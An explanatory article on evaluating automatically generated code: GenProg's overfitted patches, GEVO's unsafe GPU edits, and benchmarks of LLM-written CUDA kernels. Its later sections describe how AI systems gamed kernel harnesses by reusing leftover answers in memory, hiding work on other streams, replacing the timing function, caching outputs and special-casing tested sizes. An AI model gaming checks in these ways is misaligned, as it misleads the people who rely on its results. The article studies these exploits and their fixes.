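Evolved GPU code has reached users. *Genetically Improved BarraCUDA* (2015) reports that an improved version of BarraCUDA, another DNA program, had been publicly available since March 2015. Liou and colleagues attribute the speedups in this line of work almost entirely to better settings, such as the number of threads in a group, rather than changes to the kernel code. Changing settings gives a search fewer opportunities to delete a boundary check than editing the code does.

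### What memory checkers catch

AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool for C and C++, makes the compiler add a check before each memory access. It keeps a map of the bytes the program may use and places forbidden gaps around arrays. If a read lands in a gap, the program stops with an error message, even though the hardware would have allowed it.

A read can also jump over the gap. On the small SIMCoV grid, index −95 is 380 bytes before the array, so a gap of 1,000 bytes would catch it. On the large grid, a read of the point above the top row lands up to 10,000 bytes before the array and might reach another array that the program is allowed to use. AddressSanitizer would also miss the read at index 800, since that address is inside the intended array. The variant could still be rejected, because the same edit also causes reads outside the array, and one error message is enough.

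Programs typically run about twice as slowly under AddressSanitizer and use considerably more memory. The usual version checks code running on CPUs and would not check a kernel running on an NVIDIA GPU.

For those kernels, NVIDIA provides Compute Sanitizer. Its main mode checks for accesses that are out of bounds or misaligned, and other modes check for uninitialised memory and for data races, in which threads access the same memory without proper coordination. It slows programs down by an amount that depends heavily on the kernel.

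Compute Sanitizer can miss a simple out-of-bounds read. Driscoll and colleagues found an example while testing a formal equivalence checker, a tool that tries to prove that two kernels compute the same function. In the example, 64 threads each read one element of a 48-element array in shared memory, a small, fast store that a group of threads uses together. The last 16 threads read past the end and get zeros, but the code uses only the values from the first 48 threads, so the output is correct. The code ran without an error on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, and Compute Sanitizer did not report the out-of-bounds reads.

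The fix is to move the read inside the `if` that already selects the first 48 threads. Driscoll and colleagues recommend it even though both versions behave identically on current GPUs, because the out-of-bounds reads might cause errors on future hardware.

Another option is to run the kernel in an interpreter that tracks each memory access. *Formal Semantics of Heterogeneous CUDA-C* (2012) describes one that checks for illegal accesses and data races. When the researchers removed a command making the threads wait for each other, the program still printed the same sum, 767, but the interpreter warned of a possible race. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) instead gives the source code to a language model and asks it to flag any read from parts of shared memory that the kernel has not written. The model's judgement is not a proof. Conventional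 checkers can also be wrong, and *UBfuzz* (2024) is about finding bugs in them.

Liou and colleagues do not mention using a memory checker on SIMCoV. Checking every variant would have taken about 33,000 runs, with 256 variants in each of 130 rounds. Checking only the fastest program in each round would have taken 130 runs, but an unsafe edit might already have spread through much of the population by the time a program carrying it became the fastest.

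The speed measurement would need a separate run without the checker. With a tool like AddressSanitizer, the compiler would also have to add the memory tests after each mutation. If the tests were part of the code that GEVO edits, GEVO could delete them as it deleted SIMCoV's own boundary checks.

### Was the edit a defect or a discovery?

The evolved program was defective. It crashed on a 2,500×2,500 grid, whereas the original SIMCoV study used a 10,000×10,000 grid, which was too large for the memory of the GPUs in this experiment. Liou and colleagues write that removing the check is legitimate only if another change prevents the illegal accesses.

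The edit is hard to defend as specialisation, even for someone who only ever wants to simulate a 100×100 grid. Liou, Wang and colleagues argue that it is valuable to tailor a kernel to exactly the work it will do. But a user who keeps the grid at that size still can't guarantee what will be in the memory next to the array, which may change with a new driver, a different GPU or an unrelated change elsewhere in the program. The lookups that land on the wrong cell would also be incorrect on any grid.

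The edit still showed that SIMCoV spent nearly a third of its kernel instructions on a check that matters only at the edge, and it led the researchers to a correct version that was 14% faster. SIMCoV's developer said of GEVO's optimisations, "I saw how I could change my algorithm to improve its performance at scale." Steven Hofmeyr is an author of both the original SIMCoV paper and the GEVO study, so this opinion is probably not independent.

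Getting from the unsafe edit to the useful one took a lot of human work. The best SIMCoV variant contained 384 edits. The researchers first removed those that contributed less than 1% to the speedup, then traced the important ones back to the source code by hand. They also needed to test on the larger grid, because the program would have looked like a success without it.

GEVO could delete the check, but it probably could not have padded the grid to make the deletion safe. It edited only the kernels, and GPU programs normally set the size of their arrays in the code that runs on the CPU.

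## How many evolved bug fixes were correct?

GenProg's creators reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. An independent audit in 2015 found correct patches for two of the 105. That audit and another 2015 study were the first systematic attempts to count how many evolved repairs had passed their tests without fixing the program. Both distinguish a plausible patch, which passes every available test, from a correct patch, which also removes the bug without breaking anything else.

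### From a passing program to a patch

The program that GenProg's search finds usually contains at least ten times as many changes as the repair needs, according to Le Goues and colleagues. GenProg therefore compares this program with the original and discards every change that does not affect the test results. The remaining patches averaged 5.1 lines across 16 programs.

The Zune date routine shows how this works. It starts from 1980 and subtracts one year's worth of days at a time:

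```c
year = 1980;
while (days > 365) {
    if (isLeapYear(year)) {
        if (days > 366) {
            days -= 366;
            year += 1;
        }
    } else {
        days -= 365;
        year += 1;
    }
}
```

On the last day of a leap year, `days` is 366. That is more than 365, so the loop continues, but it is not more than 366, so the routine subtracts nothing and repeats forever. The variant that passed all seven tests had changed the leap-year part to this:

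```c
if (days > 366) {
    // days -= 366;    deleted
    year += 1;
} else {
    days -= 366;    // added
}
days -= 366;        // added
```

GenProg then removed the addition in the `else` branch, because the tests still passed without it. In the final patch, the routine subtracts 366 days in every leap year and adds a year only if more than 366 days were left. A count of 366 therefore drops to zero, and the loop stops with the correct year.

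The addition in the `else` branch alone would have repaired the bug, with one edit instead of two. GenProg did not find this shorter patch because it uses delta debugging, which removes groups of edits, then smaller groups, for as long as the tests still pass. It stops when removing any single remaining edit would make a test fail, which does not guarantee the smallest possible patch.

Minimisation also uses the same tests as the search, so it cannot turn a wrong patch into a right one. Even the Zune patch is correct only if nothing but the year matters. It leaves 0 in `days` where a correct calculation would leave 366, so any later code that used `days` to work out the month would get it wrong.

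### Fifty-five out of 105

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported the large experiment. To avoid choosing easy bugs, they searched the histories of eight C programs, including PHP, Python and the image library libtiff, for points where a program began to pass a test it had previously failed. The programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests in total, and every bug came with a human developer's fix.

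Programs this large took up too much memory to evolve whole, so GenProg now evolved lists of edits. It could also replace one statement with another, but no longer swapped two. GenProg first scored each candidate on the failing tests and a random tenth of the others, and ran the full test suite only on candidates that passed all of these. For each bug, it ran ten parallel searches of up to 12 hours each on rented cloud machines.

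GenProg produced patches for 55 of the bugs, at an average of $7.32 and 96 minutes each, but a bug counted as repaired once a patch passed its tests. Le Goues and colleagues compared two of the patches with the human fixes in detail, and wrote that they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches by hand.

This was consistent with the other 2012 paper by Le Goues and colleagues, which defines a repair as a set of changes that makes a program pass a set of tests. They took the definition from earlier work by Martin Rinard, who later became one of the auditors.

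### Patches that failed their own tests

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) audited the published patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, usually known as the Kali paper after a repair tool it introduced. They applied the patches and compared the programs' outputs on the test inputs with the correct outputs. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches produced the right output on every test. For 37 of the 55 supposedly repaired bugs, no patch did.

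The other 304 patches passed because of errors in the test harness. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that a program exited with code zero, and did not check the image it produced. Of GenProg's 155 patches for libtiff, 137 gave a wrong output on at least one test. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's developers had written these scripts.

PHP's harness had a more basic flaw in addition to the decoding error that counted a crash as a pass. The script that ran each test and reported the result was a PHP program, and the harness ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore make this script exit with code zero after a test had failed, without changing the test files.

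Qi and colleagues then examined the 110 plausible patches and found five correct ones, covering two bugs. For every incorrect patch, they provided a test that the patched program failed and the developers' version passed, so their verdict does not depend on whether a patch looked like the developers' fix.

They also audited RSRepair, which replaces evolution with random search, and AE, which tries edits in a fixed order. Both had inherited weaknesses from GenProg's harness.

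| System | Bugs attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

### A tool that only deletes

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting a single statement or block, or inserting a single early return or exit. Typically, only one test used the buggy feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without breaking any others. GenProg's empty list had passed a test for sorted order in much the same way.

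Some of these deletions were dangerous. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, reopening a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to decompress non-empty files or store integers in an array. Some removed initialisation code, so the program passed only if the uninitialised memory happened to hold suitable values.

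Kali was a test of how much GenProg's search had added. It can force an `if` statement to go one way, make a function return early, or delete a statement. It tries its candidates in a fixed order, without evolution, and in the successful runs there were fewer than 1,700 per bug. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, including both bugs that GenProg had repaired correctly. Deleting code is sometimes the right repair, and for two of those three bugs, the human developers had also simply deleted an `if` statement.

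The comparison of plausible patches is somewhat unfair to GenProg. Kali ran with a corrected harness, while GenProg's searches had ended when the faulty harness accepted a patch. If those searches had continued, some might have found a plausible patch.

Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with a corrected harness and added tests that exposed its earlier bad patches. GenProg then produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests to rule out these patches too, it produced none. The added tests stopped GenProg from accepting wrong patches but did not help it find correct ones.

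GenProg may have found few correct patches partly because there were few for it to find. SPR, a later repair system by two of the auditors, could express a correct patch for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have produced only three of those patches because it could only delete statements and copy existing ones. Qi and colleagues also classed 36 of the benchmark's cases as deliberate changes to what a program does, rather than bugs.

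The score also gave the search little guidance, because it could not reflect partial progress. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so no score lay between that of the broken program and that of a plausible patch.

The audit covers one benchmark, though GenProg's creators had built it to be representative. Qi and colleagues also looked at 11 bugs from GenProg's earlier papers and judged nine of the repairs incorrect. Both correct repairs fixed example programs of fewer than 30 lines, one of which was the Zune routine. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of 42 plausible patches for Java bugs, produced by GenProg, Kali and a third tool, in which only eight were undoubtedly correct.

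### A second set of tests

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how well patches did on tests that the search had not used. The researchers collected 998 buggy versions of six short programs from an introductory C course, with tasks such as finding the median of three numbers or counting syllables.

Each task had two independent test suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated most of the other by running the instructor's solution through KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and generates inputs to reach its different branches. A repair tool used one suite during its search, and the researchers held back the other to test the result.

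Using the instructor's tests, GenProg found patches that passed all of them for 60% of the 778 programs that had failed at least one. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, as did the median patch from RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call TrpAutoRepair. They do not report what share of patches overfitted, but a median of 75% means that at least half failed one or more held-out tests.

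The students did not do significantly better. They could not see the instructor's tests, but they could submit as often as they liked and learn how many they had passed. Their final versions also overfitted, so overfitting is not limited to automated searches.

### Which tests and which programs

To study the effect of test coverage, Smith and colleagues gave the tools either the full test suite or a random 25%, 50% or 75% of it. Patches made with more tests passed more of the held-out tests. The trend was statistically significant, but coverage explained only a small part of the variation between patches.

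It made a bigger difference who had written the tests. When the tools used KLEE's tests and the researchers held out the instructor's, the patches did much worse. One student's median function shows why. It failed one test in each suite, because it returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg produced a patch that passed all six of KLEE's tests, partly by adding this:

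```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one of KLEE's tests reached this line with the second number smaller than the first. Its inputs were 2, 0 and 1, whose median is the third number. For 6, 2 and 8, the patched function also returns the third number, 8, but the median is 6. The original program passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched one passed five.

This example shows why coverage alone can be a misleading measure of tests. KLEE's tests reached every branch of the instructor's solution, but they contained many repeated numbers and left out several orderings. A student's program can have different branches and mistakes, which tests that cover the instructor's solution may miss.

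A repair can also make a program worse overall, and the risk depended on how many tests the program already passed. RSRepair's patches tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed when the program already passed most of its tests. GenProg's fitted trend went the other way, with patches that on average did net harm to programs that had passed fewer than 75% of the tests and made little difference to better ones. The paper's written conclusion that both tools improved the low-quality programs overall does not match its own graph for GenProg. It is safer to conclude that neither tool reliably improved a program that already worked fairly well.

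Smith and colleagues also tried two possible remedies. They minimised GenProg's patches, which overfitted just as much as before, although shorter patches might seem less likely to contain special cases. They then combined several patches for the same bug and took the most common output as the answer. This did not significantly improve GenProg's results, because the patches' mistakes were too similar.

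The programs were tiny, and the instructor's solutions had 13 to 24 lines. Smith and colleagues accepted this because they needed many bugs with two thorough test suites each. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often patches for a program like PHP would fail, but the experiment isolates the effect of the tests better than an audit of large programs could.

### What GenProg's creators replied

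The critics and the creators partly overlapped. Claire Le Goues, first author on the 2012 study, also co-wrote *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, and Qi and colleagues thank Westley Weimer for comments on a draft of their audit.

Part of the response was a new benchmark called ManyBugs. Le Goues's research group, squaresLab, asks researchers to use it instead of the 2012 data. When Qi and colleagues submitted their audit, the ManyBugs developers had corrected the error that let PHP crashes pass, but the harness still ran PHP's test script on the patched interpreter, and libtiff's scripts still checked only the exit code. The group's project page, *Evolutionary Program Repair*, presents the original result of 55 out of 105 bugs.

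In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues describe GenProg's main contribution as an existence proof that a program could automatically generate useful patches for real bugs in real software. They consider many details of the algorithm less important. They call the reliance on tests controversial, but say it allowed GenProg to work on ordinary C programs, which rarely come with a formal specification. They acknowledge that tests are always partial, but do not discuss the audit's figures.

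They do object that the standard researchers now commonly apply, comparing a patch with the developer's own fix, is probably too strict. Their example is a patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server that attackers could crash with a malformed request. GenProg deleted the loop that handled large request tags, which limited the server to 127 tags. OpenLDAP defines only about 30, so in practice the patched server behaved like the one with the human fix.

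The retrospective also revisits an experiment with a web server running PHP, in which GenProg closed a security hole by disabling the replacement of single characters in strings. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share whose responses changed was not statistically different from zero. If an attack is under way and no programmer is available, losing a rarely used feature may well be better than leaving the hole open.

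These are reasonable arguments about usefulness, but they do little to change the 2015 count. Qi and colleagues had a failing test for each patch they rejected, and 304 of the 414 patches failed tests they were supposed to have passed. The existence proof is also weaker than it first appeared. GenProg repaired two of the 105 bugs correctly, but Kali repaired the same two by deletion, so they do not show that evolution was needed.

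A wrong patch can still help a programmer find the bug. Kali's patches often changed the same line or function as the developer's fix, and Qi and colleagues recommend them for this purpose. But the retrospective cites a 2024 study in which overfitted suggestions made programmers less likely to debug successfully. Correct suggestions improved programmers' chances more than overfitted ones reduced them, so the value of such a tool depends on how often its suggestions are correct.

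Researchers changed how they evaluate repairs around the time of the audits. Le Goues and colleagues write that researchers now use held-out tests, generated tests and random inputs, usually alongside a manual comparison with the developer's fix.

### Patches written by language models

Language models can also produce patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), which studies many kinds of faulty repair by language models under the name "hallucination", includes a patch by Anthropic's Claude for a bug in a Java charting library. To copy a whole data series, the library copied the range from the first item to the last. For an empty series, that range was 0 to −1, and the copy failed. Claude's patch avoided using that range and passed all the developers' tests, but it did not make copying work as the developers intended. Someone had to read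 the patch to find this fault because the tests could not detect it.

In that study, overfitted patches made up 16.38% of the hallucinations observed in repairs. This percentage is not comparable to GenProg's failure rates because it is a share of faulty repairs only, whereas the figures in the Kali audit are shares of all the patches published for GenProg.

In newer systems, the tests may come from a language model. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examined this on a benchmark of problems reported by users of real software projects. These reports usually describe the problem in words, without a runnable test, so several repair systems generate tests from the report, and some revise the tests and the patch together. If the model misunderstands the report, the same mistake can end up in both, and the patch will pass. GenProg's tests could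 be too weak, but its search could not change them to suit a patch.

SWE-bench normally hides its tests while the model works and uses them only to judge the final patch, whereas GenProg used its tests both to guide the search and to decide whether it had succeeded. A model's patch that passes SWE-bench's hidden tests has therefore passed a kind of held-out check, although those tests may also be too weak to catch every wrong patch.

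In the closest recent counterpart to the experiment by Smith and colleagues, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs that had been evolved to solve contest problems, not to fix bugs. The two studies also define overfitting differently.

GenProg and language models also make different kinds of mistakes. GenProg could add a condition for one awkward input only if the program already contained a suitable statement to copy, so its wrong patches mostly deleted code. A language model can write correct fixes that GenProg could never have assembled, but it can also write a special case for the failing input. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, notes that this flexibility increases the number of plausible but incorrect repairs a system can produce. A model may also have seen the developers' fix for an old public bug during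 training. In that case, a correct patch would not show that the model can repair new bugs. GenProg does not have this problem because it only copies code from the buggy program.

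## How do generated GPU kernels earn false speedups?

GEVO made SIMCoV faster by editing human-written kernels. Language models can write whole kernels, and since early 2025 several research groups have used them to search for fast ones. Many of the largest speedups they found were false, because the program skipped work, distorted the timing or was compared with needlessly slow code.

Much of this research uses KernelBench, a benchmark whose main part has 250 tasks. Each task is a short program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model must replace it with a faster kernel that gives the same output, written in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. The first 100 tasks are single operations such as matrix multiplication, the next 100 are short sequences of operations, and the last 50 are whole neural networks.

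The test harness runs the PyTorch code and the candidate on the same random inputs, compares their outputs, allowing a small difference, and times both programs. The speedup is the PyTorch time divided by the candidate's time, so a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds where PyTorch takes 6 has a speedup of 3x.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that evolves CUDA kernels, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). A language model first translates PyTorch code into a working kernel. In each later round, a mix of models generates four new kernels, and the system tests and times them. The next prompt contains up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest to show which changes helped.

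Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). But in the technical report, the median speedup was 1.52x on the 186 of 250 tasks where the system matched or beat PyTorch. Speedups of 50x or more came from a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix and some three-dimensional convolutions.

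Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups, and by 24 February Sakana had admitted in a statement that some kernels had escaped the correctness check through "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The system had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had made the harness more robust and promised to revise its results. The newsletter Import AI (2025) mentioned the episode that week as another example of specification gaming.

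Before publication, Sakana had already found that some kernels reused results from an earlier PyTorch run, and it discarded those kernels' results. Its researchers therefore knew that the search could produce kernels that exploited the tests, but they still published false speedups.

### Answers left over in memory

The statement does not explain the memory exploit, but the exploit probably used a flaw that other researchers found in KernelBench's harness. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used KernelBench to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. They noticed that the harness ran the PyTorch reference immediately before the candidate, and that the candidate's output could end up in the memory that had just held the reference output.

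A harness with this flaw might look like this in simplified form:

```python
expected = reference(x).cpu()   # copy the answer to main memory
output = candidate(x)           # may reuse the answer's old GPU memory
passed = torch.allclose(output.cpu(), expected)
```

The first line computes the right answer on the GPU, copies it to the computer's main memory and releases the GPU memory. PyTorch keeps the released block without erasing it and gives it to the next part of the program that needs one of that size. The candidate then reserves space for its own output, usually with `torch.empty`, which leaves the old contents in place because the kernel is supposed to overwrite them.

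A generated kernel can skip work and still pass if its output memory holds the correct answer left over from the reference run. For example, if the right answer is 3, 1, 4, 1 and the kernel calculates only the first two numbers, the leftover 4 and 1 complete the output, and the kernel passes after doing half the work. A kernel that writes nothing at all can pass the same way. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's creators, lists such empty kernels among the common exploits.

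Unlike SIMCoV's missing boundary checks, this exploit involves no out-of-bounds read. The candidate owns the memory and returns what is in it.

Baronio and colleagues fixed the flaw by running the candidate first, before the answer for that input exists. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes another fix, which keeps the reference output in its GPU memory until the comparison is over, so that PyTorch can't give that memory to the candidate. With the first fix, an answer to an earlier test might still be in memory. It would normally be wrong for the new input, but it could pass if the task's output hardly changes between inputs.

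### Work that the timer misses

A GPU takes its commands from queues called streams. To time a kernel, KernelBench put a start marker in the main stream, ran the candidate, and put an end marker in the same stream. A candidate that sends its work to a second stream leaves almost nothing between the two markers. The GPU still does all the work, and if it finishes before the harness compares the outputs, the candidate passes with a very short measured time.

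In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this exploit while training a model by reinforcement learning. Of the 250 kernels the model generated, 82 (32.8%) used extra streams to avoid the timer, which produced a false overall speedup of 18x. They then made the main stream wait for all the others before the end marker. Their final speedups averaged 3.12x, with a median of 1.42x.

A candidate can also delay its computation until the timer has stopped. GitHub users reported one such case to Li and colleagues. The program returned an object that looked like a tensor, PyTorch's type for arrays of numbers, but contained only the two matrices to be multiplied. The multiplication ran when the harness compared the outputs. To prevent this, Li and colleagues accept only ordinary tensors with allocated memory.

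Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a subtler case from a benchmark that NVIDIA built with its own harness. The candidate used a CUDA graph, a recorded list of GPU commands that a program can replay with little overhead. During recording, the kernel ran on the wrong stream. It wrote the correct output, but its commands were not recorded. Every replay in the timing loop then did nothing, while the correct output from the first pass stayed in memory. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake and receive the same excellent score.

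Other candidates altered the timer. In Python, a program can replace a function defined elsewhere in the same process, which programmers call monkey patching. Agents in the NVIDIA study replaced `Event.elapsed_time`, the function that reports the time between two markers, with one that returned a smaller number. The harness now checks before and after each run that its important functions are still at their original memory addresses.

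*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids most of these problems by running the kernel inside a real AI framework and timing the whole job from a separate process. This timing includes work on any stream or thread, and the kernel cannot tamper with the timer. Later computations use the kernel's output immediately, so the kernel has to produce it.

### Stored answers and cheaper arithmetic

One run of a fast kernel is hard to time accurately, so harnesses repeat it. NVIDIA's harness times 50 runs in each of three trials. If the inputs stay the same, a program can calculate the answer once, store it and return the stored copy on later runs.

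Some of the programs in CUDA-L1 used the input's memory address to decide whether they had seen it before:

```python
key = x.data_ptr()
if key in self.cache:
    return self.cache[key]
```

The same address can hold different numbers at different times. When new inputs were stored at an old address, the program returned the answer for the earlier inputs. This should have failed the correctness check, but Li and colleagues found a few cases in which the error was within the tolerance. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs before each run and shift their addresses by 256 bytes, so the address never matches one from an earlier run.

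Li and colleagues also found programs that shrank the problem, for example by processing a smaller batch than the task specified, and they now forbid this in their instructions to the model.

Speedups from lower precision are harder to classify. A program can convert 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, do the arithmetic faster, and convert the result back. A common 16-bit format keeps only about three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven for 32 bits, but some tasks don't need more. Lin and colleagues allow the conversion if the input and output types match and the results meet a tight tolerance. Under a looser tolerance, the program could pass even if the user needed the extra digits, which would make the pass unintended.

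### Passing without a new kernel

Some programs pass by using the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, a small model often copied the reference or inherited its methods. It also wrote broken kernels inside a `try` block that fell back to PyTorch when they failed.

Copying gives a speedup of about 1x, which sounds harmless, but their scoring rule made it attractive. A correct program earned

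score = 0.3 + speedup

and an incorrect one earned zero. A copy of the reference therefore scored about 1.3. A genuine kernel at half PyTorch's speed scored 0.8, and a kernel with one small mistake scored nothing. A model that could rarely write a correct kernel did best by copying.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model, but it still wrote kernels for the easy operations and left the compute-heavy convolutions to PyTorch. They then gave a score of zero to any program that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations or the words `try`, `except` or `pass`. The rule is crude because a legitimate program might use `try` for another purpose.

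A rule that only requires a custom kernel to be present is easy to satisfy. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), another reinforcement-learning project, describes programs that used PyTorch for the calculation and then ran a kernel that only copied the result. Others ran a kernel and discarded its output, or defined one and never called it.

### Tasks with little to compute

A flaw in the task can also produce a large speedup without any tampering. Sakana's researchers examined this in their September 2025 follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a revised version of their evolutionary system on KernelBench's first 200 tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered compromised.

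They give two examples of compromised tasks. The first is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, one of the operations that Sakana had advertised in February. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along one diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row of the other matrix:

| Diagonal matrix | Other matrix | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 0 | 5 6 | 10 12 |
| 0 3 | 7 8 | 21 24 |

To multiply a diagonal matrix by a second matrix, KernelBench's PyTorch code built the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and did an ordinary matrix multiplication. The evolved kernel multiplied each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which takes *N* times fewer multiplications when there are *N* rows. It ran 51 times as fast.

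The simplification is legitimate because the kernel is correct for every input. Li and colleagues count a 64x speedup on the same task among CUDA-L1's successes. But a programmer could get much of that gain by changing one line of the PyTorch code, without writing a kernel. The speedup is real for anyone who was using the slow code, but it is poor evidence of skill at writing GPU kernels.

The second example had a speedup of 123x. The task applied a three-dimensional convolution, averaged the results into a single channel, added a constant and applied softmax across the channels. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so with only one channel its output is always 1. The remaining steps took the hyperbolic tangent and multiplied by a fixed scale, so every output was about 0.76 times the scale, whatever the input.

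The evolved kernel wrote that constant. Its source code still contains all the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them. Someone skimming the code would see a complete convolution and might not notice that the GPU probably never ran it.

This kernel is also correct for every input of the required shape, because the right answer is always 0.76 times the scale. A held-out test with new random numbers would therefore not have rejected it. The fault is mainly in the task, which included a compute-heavy calculation and then discarded the result, though Sakana's researchers call the kernel cheating.

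The average speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when the researchers excluded 88 of the 200 tasks. In 26 of these, the outputs failed at least one numerical filter, for example because they were very close to zero or barely changed with the input. The other 62 were excluded only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the PyTorch code inefficient or redundant. The fall therefore doesn't measure how much of the speedup came from broken correctness checks. If both figures are simple averages over tasks, the excluded tasks averaged about 5.2x, which includes speedups from both constant answers and sensible rewrites of slow code.

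The numerical filters came from METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had removed 43 of KernelBench's tasks. The Stanford lab later repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced a few. It also made many of them larger, because some had run for only a few microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could account for most of the measured time. The running time of one simple operation rose from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

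### Sakana's replacement tests

The follow-up paper introduced robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels with several kinds of starting values and input shapes. On its tasks, the best evolved kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. But some of them lost speed on input shapes that were not used during the search.

The new system also uses language models to check each kernel before it runs on a GPU. One checker looks for compilation errors, one for faulty memory access and one for wrong numerical results. Each round produces eight kernels, and the four with the most approvals are then tested on a GPU. The researchers tuned the three checkers' prompts on 30 kernels each, half of them correct, and report accuracies of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.73.

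The checkers clearly help, since guessing would score 0.5 on such a balanced set, and they raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% in the forward calculations. But with only 30 kernels, an accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Results on the kernels used for tuning also tend to overstate accuracy, though the prompts worked on about 20 new kernels too. The checkers mainly save GPU time by catching ordinary mistakes, and these accuracies don't show how well they would catch a kernel that exploits the timer.

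*KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reward for false speedups by capping the score. Its evolutionary system gives full marks to any correct kernel that reaches a target speedup, normally 2x. A false 50x speedup therefore scores no higher than a real 2x speedup, though it can still displace a real 1.5x speedup.

### Kernels that fit the tested sizes

A kernel can do all the required work on the tested inputs and still give a misleading speedup. Gallego (2026) studied this in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, using an evolutionary loop with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each round, a model proposed one kernel for an Apple GPU, and the loop kept it if it scored better than the current one. After the search, Gallego tested the best kernel on a held-out configuration, such as a new problem size.

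The searches produced 53 kernels that improved the score by at least 5%, but 16 of them (30%) gave no comparable gain on the held-out configuration. In one cryptographic task, the instructions called for code that worked for any value of a parameter *d*, but every tested configuration had *d* = 2. Claude wrote a special fast path for that value and achieved an 8.14x speedup. With *d* = 3, the kernel took the general path and ran at 0.90x, slower than the search's starting program.

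Gallego checked all 16 failures by hand:

- Nine kernels were tuned to the tested configurations and slow elsewhere.
- Two were wrong on configurations that the search had not tested.
- Three used a strategy that suited only the test data or sizes.
- Two were genuine improvements with no room to show it, because the starting program already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out test.

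Without the last two, the figure is 14 of 53, or 26%. The count also missed some special-casing. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four kernels contained a fast path written for it. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the searches, those fast paths disappeared.

### How often did NVIDIA's agents cheat?

The largest count comes from SOL-ExecBench. Lin and colleagues ran language-model agents on its 235 problems to produce strong solutions for later programs to beat. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, which implies a total of about 4,060.

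| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work on a hidden stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row covers the cases outside the four types that the paper counts individually. It includes programs that ran work on hidden threads and programs that stopped doing the calculation once they had passed the first correctness check.

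Lower precision accounts for 44% of the rejections and is the most debatable type. Without it, the rate is about 8%. The 134 altered timers are much clearer cases, because there is no legitimate reason for a kernel to replace the function that reports the time.

These counts include only what the harness and a language-model judge detected. Lin and colleagues do not report how many exploits the judge missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected. Some submissions contained compiled machine code hidden in a text string, so someone reading the source could not see what the code did. People therefore also review any solution before it becomes a baseline.

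Another check compares the measured time with the fastest time the hardware could possibly achieve. The Stanford lab works through an example for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100 GPU. The job takes about 137 billion operations, and the GPU can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so it needs at least

137 billion / 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

A shorter time means that the kernel did not do all these operations, but omitting some can be legitimate. The fast kernel for diagonal matrices, for example, could beat a limit calculated for full multiplication because it correctly omits most of the operations. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation of the limit.

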